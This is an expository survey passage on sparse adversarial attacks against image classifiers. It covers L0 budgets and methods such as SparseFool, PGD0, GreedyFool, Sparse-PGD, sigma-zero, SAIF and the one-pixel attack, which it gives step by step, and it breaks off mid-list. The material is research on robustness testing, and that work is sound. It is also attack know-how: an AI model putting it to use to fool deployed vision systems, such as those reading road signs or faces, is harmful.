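# Sparse adversarial attacks on vision models: changing a few pixels or frames, and how well the effect transfers between models

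## What counts as a sparse attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, and most of that deals with faint noise spread over the whole picture. A sparse adversarial attack instead changes only a small number of pixels, often drastically. In video, the attacker can also make the attack sparse by altering only a few frames.

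### Scores, margins and the formal definition

An image classifier turns pixel values into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score among all the others:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a cat 7.1 for "cat" and 5.8 for "dog", with every other label lower. It correctly picks "cat", by a margin of 1.3. An attacker causes an error by pushing that margin below zero. The margin shrinks before the label flips, so an attacker who can read the scores can tell which changes help.

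*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes a sparse attack as a pair: the support $S$, which is the set of pixels that the attacker changes, and a change $v_i$ for each pixel in it. The attacked image is then

$$x'_i = x_i + v_i \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad x'_i = x_i \ \text{ everywhere else,}$$

with every $x'_i$ still a legal colour. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, use the same split into positions and contents. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write it as a product, an array of magnitudes multiplied by a mask of zeros and ones. The notation is a matter of taste, but the split is not. Magnitudes vary smoothly, whereas a pixel is either in the support or out of it, and that all-or-nothing choice causes most of the trouble.

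The number of pixels in the support is the L0 count, written $\|\delta\|_0$ for a change $\delta$. Dividing it by the number of pixels in the image gives the density. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) uses this ratio, averaged over images, and calls it "sparsity", as many papers do. Awkwardly, a higher "sparsity" then means more changed pixels.

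### Fewest pixels, or a fixed budget

Papers on sparse attacks solve one of two problems. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, look for the smallest change that causes an error:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that the classifier errs on } x + \delta$$

Other papers fix a budget of $k$ pixels in advance and ask whether an error is possible within it:

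$$\min_{\delta} m(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_0 \le k$$

In principle, an exact answer to either the minimum-pixel problem or the fixed-budget problem settles the other. If the smallest set of pixels that can fool the classifier on some image has 12 pixels, an attack can succeed with any budget of at least 12 and must fail with less. Real algorithms find good sets rather than the best ones, though, so a method built for one problem can look poor on the other. Two published objections of this kind seem fair. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, object that PGD₀, a gradient method of Croce and Hein's, has to use its whole budget even when it doesn't need to. Zhong and Liu object that GreedyFool and similar methods do not strictly limit the pixel count, and that their performance drops sharply when their output is trimmed to a fixed budget.

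The two problems also produce different statistics. Fewest-pixels papers report the median number of pixels changed, while fixed-budget papers report either a success rate or the share of images that the classifier still gets right, both of which mean little without $k$. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested its attack on an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. The classifier still got 6.0% of test images right with a budget of 5 pixels and 0.1% with a budget of 10.

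A budget can also be an average across images, which is looser than a limit on each image. An average density of 10% lets the attacker change 20% of a difficult image by changing less of an easy one. Song and Jung checked two earlier attacks tuned to an average of about 10% and found that over 60% of the individual images exceeded that figure.

### Pixels and colour channels

A colour pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of the three changes, and most work on sparse image attacks now does the same. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts each number separately, so a 32 by 32 image has 3,072 values that can change rather than 1,024 pixels.

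A budget of $k$ pixels allows changes to up to $3k$ channel values, so it permits every change that a budget of $k$ channel values does. Croce and colleagues call the two settings "not directly comparable", and their tests of the same attack in both show that the gap can be large. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes usually resized to 224 by 224 pixels, a VGG network misclassified 98.2% of images after changes to 50 pixels and 92.8% after changes to 50 channel values. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images to make it more robust, the figures were 81.0% for 24 pixels and 38.3% for 24 channel values. None of these runs limited how much each value could change.

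The unit may even determine which attack looks best. Cinà and colleagues counted channel values and found that σ-zero beat fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counted pixels and tested nine hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, allowing 20 pixels to change by any amount. It found that the classifiers still got 19 to 37% of images right under σ-zero, compared with 3 to 12% under its own attack. The models and the number of search steps also differ between the two papers, so the unit is probably not the whole explanation. Still, an attack that minimises the number of changed channel values has no reason to group them in the same pixel, which puts it at a disadvantage when pixels are counted.

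### How far each pixel may move

An uncapped attack can set a changed pixel to any valid colour. A capped attack can change each colour value only by a limited amount, such as 10 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Dong and colleagues ran the same attack on ImageNet with three caps. It needed to change a median of 27 pixels (roughly 0.03% of the image) with the full range of 255, 41 pixels with a cap of 100, and 222.5 pixels (roughly 0.25%) with a cap of 10.

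The reason is easiest to see with a linear approximation. Let $g_{ic}$ be the rate at which the margin changes with channel $c$ of pixel $i$. A cap of $\varepsilon$ then limits what that pixel can take off the margin to about

$$\varepsilon \sum_c |g_{ic}|$$

and the attacker has to add up such contributions until they exceed the original margin. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes every pixel worth less, so the attacker must recruit more of them, and the extra ones are weaker because the best are already in use. Taken literally, the approximation predicts that a cap 25 times smaller should cost at least 25 times as many pixels. The measured increase was about eightfold. One likely cause is that a pixel starts somewhere inside the range and can rarely travel all 255 steps. Another is that a network's response to so large a jump does not follow the gradient closely.

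Even when an attack can change each pixel by any amount, the new values must stay within the valid range for an image, 0 to 255. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports that a simpler method that ignored this range fooled a VGG-16 network on almost 100% of ImageNet images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. Clipping the values to the valid range reduced the rate to 13%.

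Caps on how much each pixel can change are mostly meant to keep an attack invisible, but they do not guarantee it. Croce and Hein show one photograph in which an uncapped attack changed 0.04% of the pixels and left obvious specks. A capped version changed 2.7% and was still visible, because even a modest change stands out against a smooth background such as sky. They then limited the change at each pixel according to how much the image already varies around it. That version also changed 2.7% of the pixels, but the changes were very hard to see.

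### Scattered pixels, patches and dense noise

The definition doesn't restrict where the changed pixels lie, so in the basic sparse attack they can be anywhere in the image. An adversarial patch confines them to one block, like a sticker, and usually lets them take any colour. Croce and colleagues treat both as sparse, along with a border around the image, which they call a "frame" (unrelated to video frames). On a 224 by 224 image, a 20 by 20 patch covers 400 pixels, or 0.8%, and a border two pixels wide covers 1,776, or 3.5%.

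A patch attack is also a different search problem from a scattered-pixel attack, where the hard part is choosing which pixels to change. A 20 by 20 patch has only 42,025 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, so the hard part is choosing its contents. Some attacks fall in between, such as the thin structured occlusions in *STROKE* (2026).

The most common dense attacks limit only the largest change to any value and can alter every pixel a little. Limiting the *sum* of all changes (the L1 norm) tends to concentrate them, but Zhong and Liu point out that it does not guarantee that only a few values change. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) use a looser definition of sparsity. They measure how unequally the change is distributed, using the Gini index that economists apply to wealth, because, they reason, nobody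 sees the tiny changes anyway. An attack that alters every pixel can be fairly sparse by that measure, even though it is dense by an L0 count.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has the model and can compute gradients, which measure how each pixel value affects the scores. This is the usual setting for worst-case testing. A query-based attacker can only submit images and see the model's output. *RLGPA* (2026) separates attacks that receive the scores from attacks that receive only the winning label. Label-only access gives much less information, because the attacker sees no sign of progress until the label changes. The label-only methods that *RLGPA* lists therefore start from an image that already fools the model and reduce the number of changed pixels. A transfer attacker never queries the victim model. They build the change on their own source model and hope it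 carries over to the victim. The term "black-box" covers both query-based and transfer attacks, so it doesn't specify whether the attacker needed to query the victim.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen in advance, which requires changing far more pixels. On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded on 15.52% of images with 200 pixels and 84.86% with 1,000 pixels, about 1.1% of the image. With 200 pixels, their untargeted attack succeeded on 47.20% of images when the change to each pixel was capped at 10, and 94.60% with no cap.

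### Why the search is hard, and why "few" needs a number

A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels. The number of ways to choose 20 of them is

$$\binom{1024}{20} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{41}$$

A machine that tested a billion supports a second would need about $10^{25}$ years to test them all, even without trying different colours. Allowing each pixel the eight extreme colours, with every channel at zero or full, multiplies the number of candidates by another $10^{18}$. Finding the smallest support is NP-hard, as Cinà and colleagues note, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

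A limit on the number of changed pixels is a nonconvex constraint: the average of two 20-pixel changes may alter 40 pixels if the two changes affect different pixels. The standard method of taking a gradient step and then returning to the nearest permitted point can therefore get stuck on a bad set of pixels. Dense attacks avoid this problem because their constraints are convex, so the average of two permitted changes is also permitted.

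An attacker needs only one support that works, so proving that a classifier is safe means ruling out all of them. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of 5-pixel supports in a 28 by 28 image at about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$. Its method computes a lower bound on the margin for a whole family of supports at once and splits the family only when the bound is too weak to prove safety. At 5 pixels, it proved safety for 87.2% of the candidate cases on small fully connected networks, taking 75 seconds on average.

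Published budgets span a wide range, and counts and densities rank them differently:

| Setting | Pixels changed | Density | Amplitude cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel of a 32 by 32 image | 1 of 1,024 | 0.1% | none |
| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, hardened CIFAR-10 models | 20 of 1,024 | 2.0% | none |
| Croce and colleagues, ImageNet | 50 of 50,176 | 0.1% | none |
| Song and Jung, ImageNet, at 224 by 224 | about 5,000 of 50,176 | 10% | 10 of 255 |

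Changing one pixel of a small image can alter the same share of the image as changing 50 pixels of a large one. The 10% setting changes a hundred times as many pixels as the 50-pixel setting, but it changes each one only slightly.

### Why researchers study it

Much of the interest in sparse attacks is in stress testing. A model can withstand faint noise across the whole image and still fail when a handful of pixels change completely, a weakness that a test with dense noise alone would miss. Sparse changes also have physical analogues. Croce and Hein mention failed pixels and dirt on a windshield, Zhong and Liu mention broken LED pixels and stickers on road signs, and Modas and colleagues mention raindrops glinting on a stop sign. But dirt lands by chance, while an attack searches for the most damaging change, so a sparse attack shows how bad a small fault *could* be, not how often one will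 cause an error. Someone tampering with a sign can choose where to place the change, but it still has to work when seen through a camera. In a preliminary test with a phone held 20 cm away, the success rate of *STROKE* fell from 99% on the digital files to 46% on photographs of them.

Sparse attacks also help show what a model relies on, since the few pixels or frames that flip its answer mark the parts of the input its decision is most sensitive to. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to medical images, driving and face recognition. Its claim that a single changed pixel can "reliably" mislead a classifier is too strong as a general statement, because the attack of Dong and colleagues fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on only 29% of images, even with two pixels and no cap on how much they could change.

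## Choosing the pixels when the model's gradients are known

A white-box attacker has to decide which pixels to change and what values to give them, and each decision depends on the other. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Pixel A has the value 0.9, and the gradient of the margin there is −3, so the margin falls by 3 per unit of added brightness. Pixel B has the value 0.2 and a gradient of −1. A can rise by only 0.1 before it is white, which takes 0.3 off the margin, whereas B can rise by 0.8, which takes off 0.8. An attacker who may change only one pixel should therefore choose B, even though A's gradient is three times as large.

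The quantity to compare is the first-order gain, the drop in the margin that the gradient predicts if pixel $i$ moves as far as it can:

$$G_i = \sum_c |g_{ic}|\, r_{ic}$$

Here $g_{ic}$ is again the gradient for colour channel $c$, and $r_{ic}$ is how far that channel can move in the helpful direction before it reaches the end of the range or the amplitude cap. A cap can reverse the order. If no value may move by more than 0.1, A's score is still 0.3 but B's falls to 0.1, so the best support for an uncapped attack can be a poor one for a capped attack.

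In a real network, changing one pixel changes the gradient at the others, so white-box attacks recompute the gradient as they go. If the network were linear, an attacker could compute $G_i$ once for every pixel and choose the $k$ pixels with the largest values. The attacks differ mainly in how they rank the pixels and whether they can undo a bad choice.

### Saliency maps

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published an early white-box sparse attack in 2016, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). The Jacobian is the table of gradients of every class score with respect to every input value. JSMA uses it to give each input value a saliency score, then searches among the most salient values for a change that produces a chosen wrong label. Ranking by gradients ignores how far each pixel's value can still change, so it can place a pixel with little room to change ahead of one with more.

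JSMA's larger problem is the amount of computation it needs, since it searches over pairs of candidates. If every channel value is a candidate, a 32 by 32 colour image has about 4.7 million pairs and a 224 by 224 image has about 11 billion. Modas and colleagues left JSMA out of their ImageNet tests for this reason. On a CIFAR-10 network, JSMA took 8.7 seconds per image and changed a median of 3.91% of the pixels, while their own method, SparseFool, took 0.69 seconds and changed a median of 1.27%.

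Published pixel counts for JSMA also vary a good deal. Croce and Hein report a median of 47 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, and Dong and colleagues report 13, although both attacked the same type of network. The two teams used different implementations of JSMA, so some of its poor results in older comparisons may be due to the code.

### SparseFool: treating the decision boundary as flat

SparseFool (2018) uses the geometry of the surface that separates one predicted class from another, instead of searching over pixels. Close to an image, this surface is often nearly flat. If it were exactly flat, a small change that crosses it would be easy to find.

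The attack first runs DeepFool, a dense attack, to find a nearby point $x_B$ on the boundary. The direction in which to cross is the difference between two gradients at that point, one for the class $a$ on the far side and one for the correct class $y$:

$$w = \nabla f_a(x_B) - \nabla f_y(x_B)$$

SparseFool then looks for the change $r$ with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) that reaches the flat boundary and keeps every value between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$:

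$$\min_r \|r\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad w^\top (x + r - x_B) = 0, \quad l \le x + r \le u$$

It solves this one channel value at a time. Among the values it has not yet used, it picks the one with the largest weight and moves it as far as the boundary requires:

$$d = \arg\max_{j \notin S} |w_j|, \qquad r_d = \frac{|w^\top (x - x_B)|}{|w_d|}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_d), \qquad x \leftarrow Q(x + r)$$

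$Q$ clips the result to the permitted range, and $S$ is the set of values already used. If clipping stops the move short of the boundary, the solver adds $d$ to $S$ and goes on to the next largest weight. Since the real boundary is flat only locally, the network may still give the correct label when the solver finishes. In that case, SparseFool computes a new boundary point and a new $w$ from the altered image and repeats the procedure.

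The parameter $\lambda$ moves the solver's target plane beyond the boundary, so that it passes through $x + \lambda(x_B - x)$. With values close to 1, the attack changes fewer pixels but fails more often and needs more rounds. Modas and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10.

SparseFool made sparse attacks practical on large images. It fooled four ImageNet networks on all 4,000 test images, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and taking 5 to 10 seconds per image. As a control, Modas and colleagues set a similar number of randomly chosen channel values to 0 or 255, which fooled the networks on only 10% to 18% of images. The attack's success therefore comes mostly from where it makes the changes. In a test on 100 images, letting pixel values change by more than about 25 steps out of 255 hardly reduced the number of pixels the attack had to change.

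### Why a small L1 norm does not mean few pixels

SparseFool minimises the L1 norm because that problem is convex and the L0 problem is not. The two problems can have different answers, even with two pixels. In the earlier example with pixels A and B, if the margin is 0.6, SparseFool's solver starts with A, which has the larger weight, and raises it until it is white, a change of 0.1 that halves the margin. It then raises B by 0.3 to remove the rest, so the total change is 0.4 over two pixels. Raising B alone by 0.6 would also have worked, and it is the better answer under the L0 count because it changes only one pixel, but its L1 norm is larger.

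Minimizing the L1 norm is known for producing sparse solutions, but limits on the pixel values make them less sparse here. Without those limits, the smallest L1 change that reaches a flat boundary would alter only the value with the largest weight. With them, that value soon reaches the end of its range, and the solver has to change the value with the next largest weight, and so on.

An L1 *limit* is looser still, because it bounds the total change but not the number of values changed. On the 0-to-1 scale, a total of 12 lets an attacker move 12 channel values of a CIFAR-10 image across their whole range, or all 3,072 values by about one step out of 255. Adding an L1 penalty to the attacker's loss has the same weakness, because at any positive weight the penalty is smaller for the two-pixel answer above (0.4 before weighting) than for the one-pixel answer (0.6).

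Modas and colleagues acknowledge that SparseFool's solutions are often suboptimal. On CIFAR-10, it changed 1.07% to 1.27% of the pixels, while a much slower query-based attack needed to change only 0.15% to 0.2%.

### PGD₀: stepping, then cutting back to the budget

PGD₀ is Croce and Hein's version of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard dense attack, for a budget of $k$ pixels. Each round takes a gradient step that increases the model's loss $L$ and then returns to the budget:

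$$z = x^{(t)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(x^{(t)})}{\|\nabla L(x^{(t)})\|_1}, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = P_k(z)$$

The step changes every pixel, and the projection $P_k$ then decides which changes survive. It clips each pixel's proposed colour $z_i$ to the valid range, giving $z_i^*$, and computes

$$\phi_i = \sum_c (z_{ic} - x_{ic})^2 - \sum_c (z_{ic} - z^*_{ic})^2$$

where $x$ is the original image. The $k$ pixels with the largest $\phi_i$ keep their clipped colours, and all the others go back to their original values.

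This score accounts for the room each pixel has to change, but only if the step is large enough. If the step is half the gradient, the target values are 2.4 for pixel A and 0.7 for pixel B. Their scores are 0.29 and 0.25, so A ranks first. If the step equals the full gradient, the scores are 0.59 and 0.96, and B ranks higher. As the step grows further, the ranking approaches the ranking by first-order gain.

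The weakness of PGD₀ is that it resets the change to every pixel outside the support after each round. To enter the support, such a pixel must change enough in a single step to compete with pixels that keep their accumulated change, so an early mistake can persist for the rest of the run. Zhong and Liu describe PGD₀ as very likely to get trapped in this way. To counter this, Croce and Hein ran the attack from ten random starting points. They also note that PGD₀ needs a separate run for every value of $k$, whereas a method that minimises the pixel count gives results for all budgets at once.

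Early results conflict on whether PGD₀ improves on SparseFool. When the attacks could change 100 pixels by any amount, Dong and colleagues found that PGD₀ fooled an ImageNet network on 78.8% of images and SparseFool on 56.0%. With the same budget, Croce and Hein got 39.3% for PGD₀ and 49.4% for SparseFool. Their test used only 89 images and grouped the ImageNet labels into nine broad classes, so mistaking one breed of dog for another did not count as an error.

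### GreedyFool: adding pixels, then pruning them

GreedyFool (2020) selects pixels in rounds until the label changes. In each round it computes the gradient at the current, partly altered image, adds the unselected pixels with the largest gradients, and changes all the pixels selected so far. With a loose amplitude cap it adds one pixel per round. With a tight cap it adds one in the first round, two in the second and so on, to save time.

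The second stage removes pixels the attack does not need. Starting with the pixel that changed least, GreedyFool restores each pixel's original value and tries the remaining changes at every overall strength up to the cap. If the model still misclassifies the image at any of these strengths, the pixel stays out of the attack; otherwise, the algorithm reapplies the pixel's change and marks it as necessary.

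Dong and colleagues measured what each stage contributes on ImageNet with a cap of 10. The adding stage alone changed 537 pixels on average. Pruning reduced that to 427, so about a fifth of the pixels that looked best when added were redundant by the end.

The full GreedyFool attack also uses a map, produced by a separately trained network, of where changes would be easy to notice. It ignores the 30% of pixels where changes would be most noticeable and gives less weight to many of the others. With the map, the attack is harder to detect but changes more pixels. The median rises from 161 pixels to the published figure of 222.5, while the accuracy of a classifier trained to spot altered images falls from 75.4% to 67.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

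Many dense attacks keep only the sign of each gradient and move every value by the same amount. When Dong and colleagues did this in GreedyFool's adding stage, the average number of pixels changed rose from 537 to 1,149. On a linear model the number should fall, because pushing every selected value to its limit lowers the margin most. Their explanation is that a dense attack adds up so many small effects that a wrong direction hardly matters, while a sparse attack changes too few values to make up for the error. That seems plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish it from overshooting, where a step moves a pixel too far for its gradient to remain accurate.

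GreedyFool still ranks candidates by gradient and ignores how much room each pixel has to change, so, setting aside the visibility map, it would add A before B. Its pruning stage can delete a poor choice but cannot replace it with a better pixel. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack from 2017 ranks pixels better in this respect. As Zhong and Liu describe it, the attack decides which changes to keep by multiplying each change by its gradient, which is close to a first-order gain. GreedyFool was still a clear advance in its day. In the uncapped CIFAR-10 tests of Dong and colleagues, it needed a median of 4 pixels, while JSMA and SparseFool both needed 13.

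### Splitting the change into a mask and a magnitude

In PGD₀ and GreedyFool, a pixel outside the support keeps its original value, and nothing records how close it came to selection. Writing the change as a magnitude times a mask makes room for such a record:

$$\delta = p \odot M$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $p$ holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, including those that the mask $M$ switches off. An attack can then adjust the colour changes and the choice of pixels separately.

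Fan, Wu and colleagues factorised the problem this way in 2020, in an attack called SAPF, but it was slow and delicate. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) reported in *SAIF* that SAPF took 1,142 seconds per ImageNet image and failed at every budget they tried. Their own attack uses the same kind of split, and Zhong and Liu took the idea from SAIF for Sparse-PGD.

Sparse-PGD keeps a second, continuous version of the mask, $\tilde M$, which holds a running score for every pixel. In each iteration it updates the proposed changes, updates the scores, and turns on the $k$ pixels with the highest scores:

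$$p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_p)\big)$$

$$\tilde M \leftarrow \tilde M + \beta\,\frac{g_{\tilde M}}{\|g_{\tilde M}\|_2}, \qquad M \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(\tilde M)\big)$$

$\Pi$ keeps $x + p$ within the valid colours, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes, and the sigmoid squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. The selection step $\mathrm{Top}_k$ has no useful gradient, since a slight change in a score usually changes nothing about which pixels are on. Sparse-PGD ignores that step when it computes the gradient for the scores, which gives

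$$g_{\tilde M,i} = \mathrm{sigmoid}'(\tilde M_i) \sum_c p_{ic}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_{ic}}$$

The sum is again the first-order gain, measured as a rise in the loss. It equals the gradient at pixel $i$ times the change that $p$ currently proposes for that pixel. If the proposed changes for A and B are 0.1 and 0.8, the sums are 0.3 and 0.8, and B moves up the ranking faster. Unlike PGD₀, the method lets a pixel build up its score over many iterations before the pixel enters the support.

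Everything then depends on whether $p$ holds a good proposal for pixels that are still switched off. Zhong and Liu tried two gradients for updating it:

$$g_p = \nabla_\delta L \odot M \quad \text{(projected)}, \qquad \tilde g_p = \nabla_\delta L \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\tilde M) \quad \text{(unprojected)}$$

The projected gradient is zero outside the mask, so the attack improves the colours of only the $k$ active pixels. The others keep whatever random change they started with. If B's random proposal is 0.05, its gain is also 0.05 and the attack doesn't select it. With the unprojected gradient, the attack keeps improving every pixel's colour. The sigmoid is always positive and the update uses only signs, so each colour value moves by the full step $\alpha$ whether or not its pixel is on, but many of those updates have no effect on the current image. Zhong and Liu found that each version beats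 the other on some models, and they run both for a thorough test.

The attack can still get stuck with the same $k$ pixels. If it has not succeeded and the mask stays the same for three iterations, Sparse-PGD replaces all the scores with random ones but keeps the colours in $p$ for the new search.

Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time, using the projected gradient against a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 20 pixels and no cap. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

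| Version of the attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| PGD₀ without restarts | 49.4% |
| With the split into mask and magnitude | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores for the mask as well | 33.9% |
| With random resets of the scores as well | 18.1% |

The split on its own made the attack worse, because it required optimising a binary mask directly, which gradient steps do badly. The improvement came from the running scores and the resets, and the size of the gain from the resets suggests that getting stuck on a bad set of pixels was a large part of the problem. The exact step sizes matter much less. Varying $\alpha$ or $\beta$ by a factor of 16 changed the final figure by at most 3 percentage points.

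Sparse-PGD is also fast enough to use during training, where a defender must generate new attacks for every batch of images. In a timing test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took 42 or 45 minutes, depending on which gradient it used, while PGD₀ took 750 minutes.

The same method can place patches and other fixed shapes. The mask then marks the positions of shapes instead of single pixels, and a convolution expands each mark into the full pattern, such as a square, a row or a letter. Changing one row of 32 pixels (3.1% of the image) cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's test accuracy from 93.9% to 1.0%.

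### σ-zero: a smooth version of the pixel count

Sparse-PGD needs a budget in advance. σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, looks for the smallest successful change instead. It replaces the L0 count, which jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves, with a smooth function that has a gradient:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

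Here $d$ is the number of channel values, the unit this attack counts. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, and a change of 1 contributes only slightly more. Increasing an already large change therefore adds almost nothing, whereas under the L1 norm doubling a change doubles its contribution.

The attack minimises a loss plus this count, divided by $d$ so that it never exceeds 1:

$$\min_\delta \ \max\big(m(x+\delta),\, 0\big) + \mathbb{1}[\text{still correct}] + \frac{1}{d}\,\hat\ell_0(\delta)$$

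The first term is the margin, cut off at zero once the model misclassifies the image. The second adds 1 while the model is right, so any successful change has a lower total than any failed one. In practice, the attack alternates between using the gradient to lower the margin while the model is right and reducing only the count once the model is wrong. Older attacks of this type had to find a suitable weight between the two aims for each image, but σ-zero does not.

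The smooth count has a loophole at the other end of the scale. A change of 0.001 contributes only about 0.001, so a thousand such changes cost no more than one large change, and smaller ones cost even less. When Cinà and colleagues ran the attack with the smooth count alone, it altered every value in the image by a little. σ-zero therefore erases small changes outright. Each iteration runs as follows, with $g$ the gradient of the whole objective:

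$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\!\left(x + \delta - \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}\right) - x$$

$$\delta_i \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ wherever } |\delta_i| < \tau, \qquad \tau \leftarrow \begin{cases} \tau + t\eta & \text{if the model errs} \\ \tau - t\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $\|g\|_\infty$, the largest absolute entry of the gradient, makes the largest step equal to $\eta$, which starts at 1 and shrinks over the run. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 0.3, and $t$ is 0.01. The threshold rises after a success, removing more values, and falls after a failure, allowing some to return. The attack keeps the sparsest successful perturbation found.

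The threshold handles A and B correctly without computing a gain. In the first iteration, the step would raise A by 1 and B by a third. Clipping cuts A's move to 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the attack erases that move and keeps B's.

On an ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of 5 of the 150,528 channel values, in 1.2 seconds per image. The closest competitor in that test needed 7 values and 232 seconds, and had to start from an image that the model already misclassified. A fast gradient method needed 12 values. These results are strong, but they count changed channel values and can't be read as pixel counts.

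### Few pixels and small changes at once

SAIF, an attack by Imtiaz and colleagues (journal version 2025), limits both the number of changed values and the size of each change.

SAIF uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from the 1950s that never needs to project its result back into the permitted set. At each step it finds the extreme point of the set that the gradient favours most, and moves part of the way towards it. The result is always legal as long as the set is convex, so SAIF lets each entry of the mask $s$ lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a total of at most $k$. For an untargeted attack, the updates are

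$$s \leftarrow s + \eta_t (z - s), \qquad p \leftarrow p + \eta_t (v - p)$$

where $z$ has ones at the $k$ entries that would increase the loss most and zeros elsewhere, and $v$ puts every proposed change at the cap, $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, depending on the sign of its gradient. The step $\eta_t$ shrinks over time, and SAIF halves it further whenever a step fails to improve the objective.

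The limit on the mask's total is another L1 limit, so the mask can spread over more than $k$ entries at partial strength. This makes the search harder but doesn't make the scoring wrong, because SAIF's published success rates use the final count of changed channel values.

SAIF fooled an ImageNet network on 89.0% of images by changing 1,000 channel values (0.37% of a 299 by 299 colour image) by at most 10 each, compared with 40.5% for GreedyFool and 38.9% for SparseFool. In targeted attacks with the same cap on each change, SAIF's success rate was 100% with 5,000 values, compared with 9.0% for GreedyFool.

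These comparisons may be unreliable. Imtiaz and colleagues report that PGD₀, with no effective cap and 200 channel values, fooled Inception-v3 on 7.8% of images. Dong and colleagues got 61.1% on the same architecture with 50 pixels, which is at most 150 channel values, so the difference in units cannot explain the gap. Another competitor in Imtiaz and colleagues' tests, the homotopy attack, reached 100% on one network and 0% on the other in all 15 settings, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a property of the attack.

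Imtiaz and colleagues also report surprising CIFAR-10 results for SAIF, with 91.2% success after changing a single channel value and only 96.4% after changing ten. Croce and Hein attacked another CIFAR-10 network by trying all eight extreme colours at every pixel and then combining the most promising changes, and they still needed a median of two pixels. The networks differ, but probably not by enough to explain so large a gap. Zhong and Liu ran SAIF against hardened models without a tight cap. They found it much weaker than Sparse-PGD and concluded that it gets trapped in local minima.

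Sparse-PGD can also work under a cap by restricting $p$. Zhong and Liu tested this with fixed shapes on an ordinary classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, which got 83.0% of unaltered images right. A circle of 208 pixels (0.4% of the image) with a cap of 8 out of 255 reduced that to 47.2%, and raising the cap to 64 reduced it to 9.0%. A letter "A" of 1,747 pixels (3.5%) reduced accuracy to 3.8% with the cap still at 8.

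## Finding the pixels by querying the model

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still change some pixels, submit the image and see whether the margin falls. Each test uses one query, and queries to a hosted model take time and may cost money or hit a rate limit. Estimating the full gradient this way is impractical for large images because a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 channel values, and testing them one at a time would take that many queries for a single step. Query-based sparse attacks therefore mostly guess a whole change, test it and build on the guesses that help, instead of estimating the gradient.

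Most sparse attacks that query the model need its scores to tell which pixel changes helped. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, says the strongest of these can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. These figures are for attacks in general, and sparse attacks often need more queries.

### The one-pixel attack

The best-known query-based sparse attack changes a single pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, allowed that pixel to take any colour and gave the attacker nothing but the class probabilities. Five numbers describe a candidate change, two for the position and three for the colour:

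$$(x,\ y,\ R,\ G,\ B)$$

A 32 by 32 image has about $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ such candidates, too many to test one by one. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a general optimisation method that improves a population of candidates by combining them. In a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 images, it works as follows:

1. Create 400 candidates with random positions. Draw their colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
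2. For each candidate, build a "child" from three randomly chosen members of the population: $x_{\text{child}} = x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3})$, with $F = 0.5$.
3. Submit the image with the child's change. If the target class gets a higher probability than it did with the existing candidate, the child replaces that candidate.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the target's probability passes 50%.

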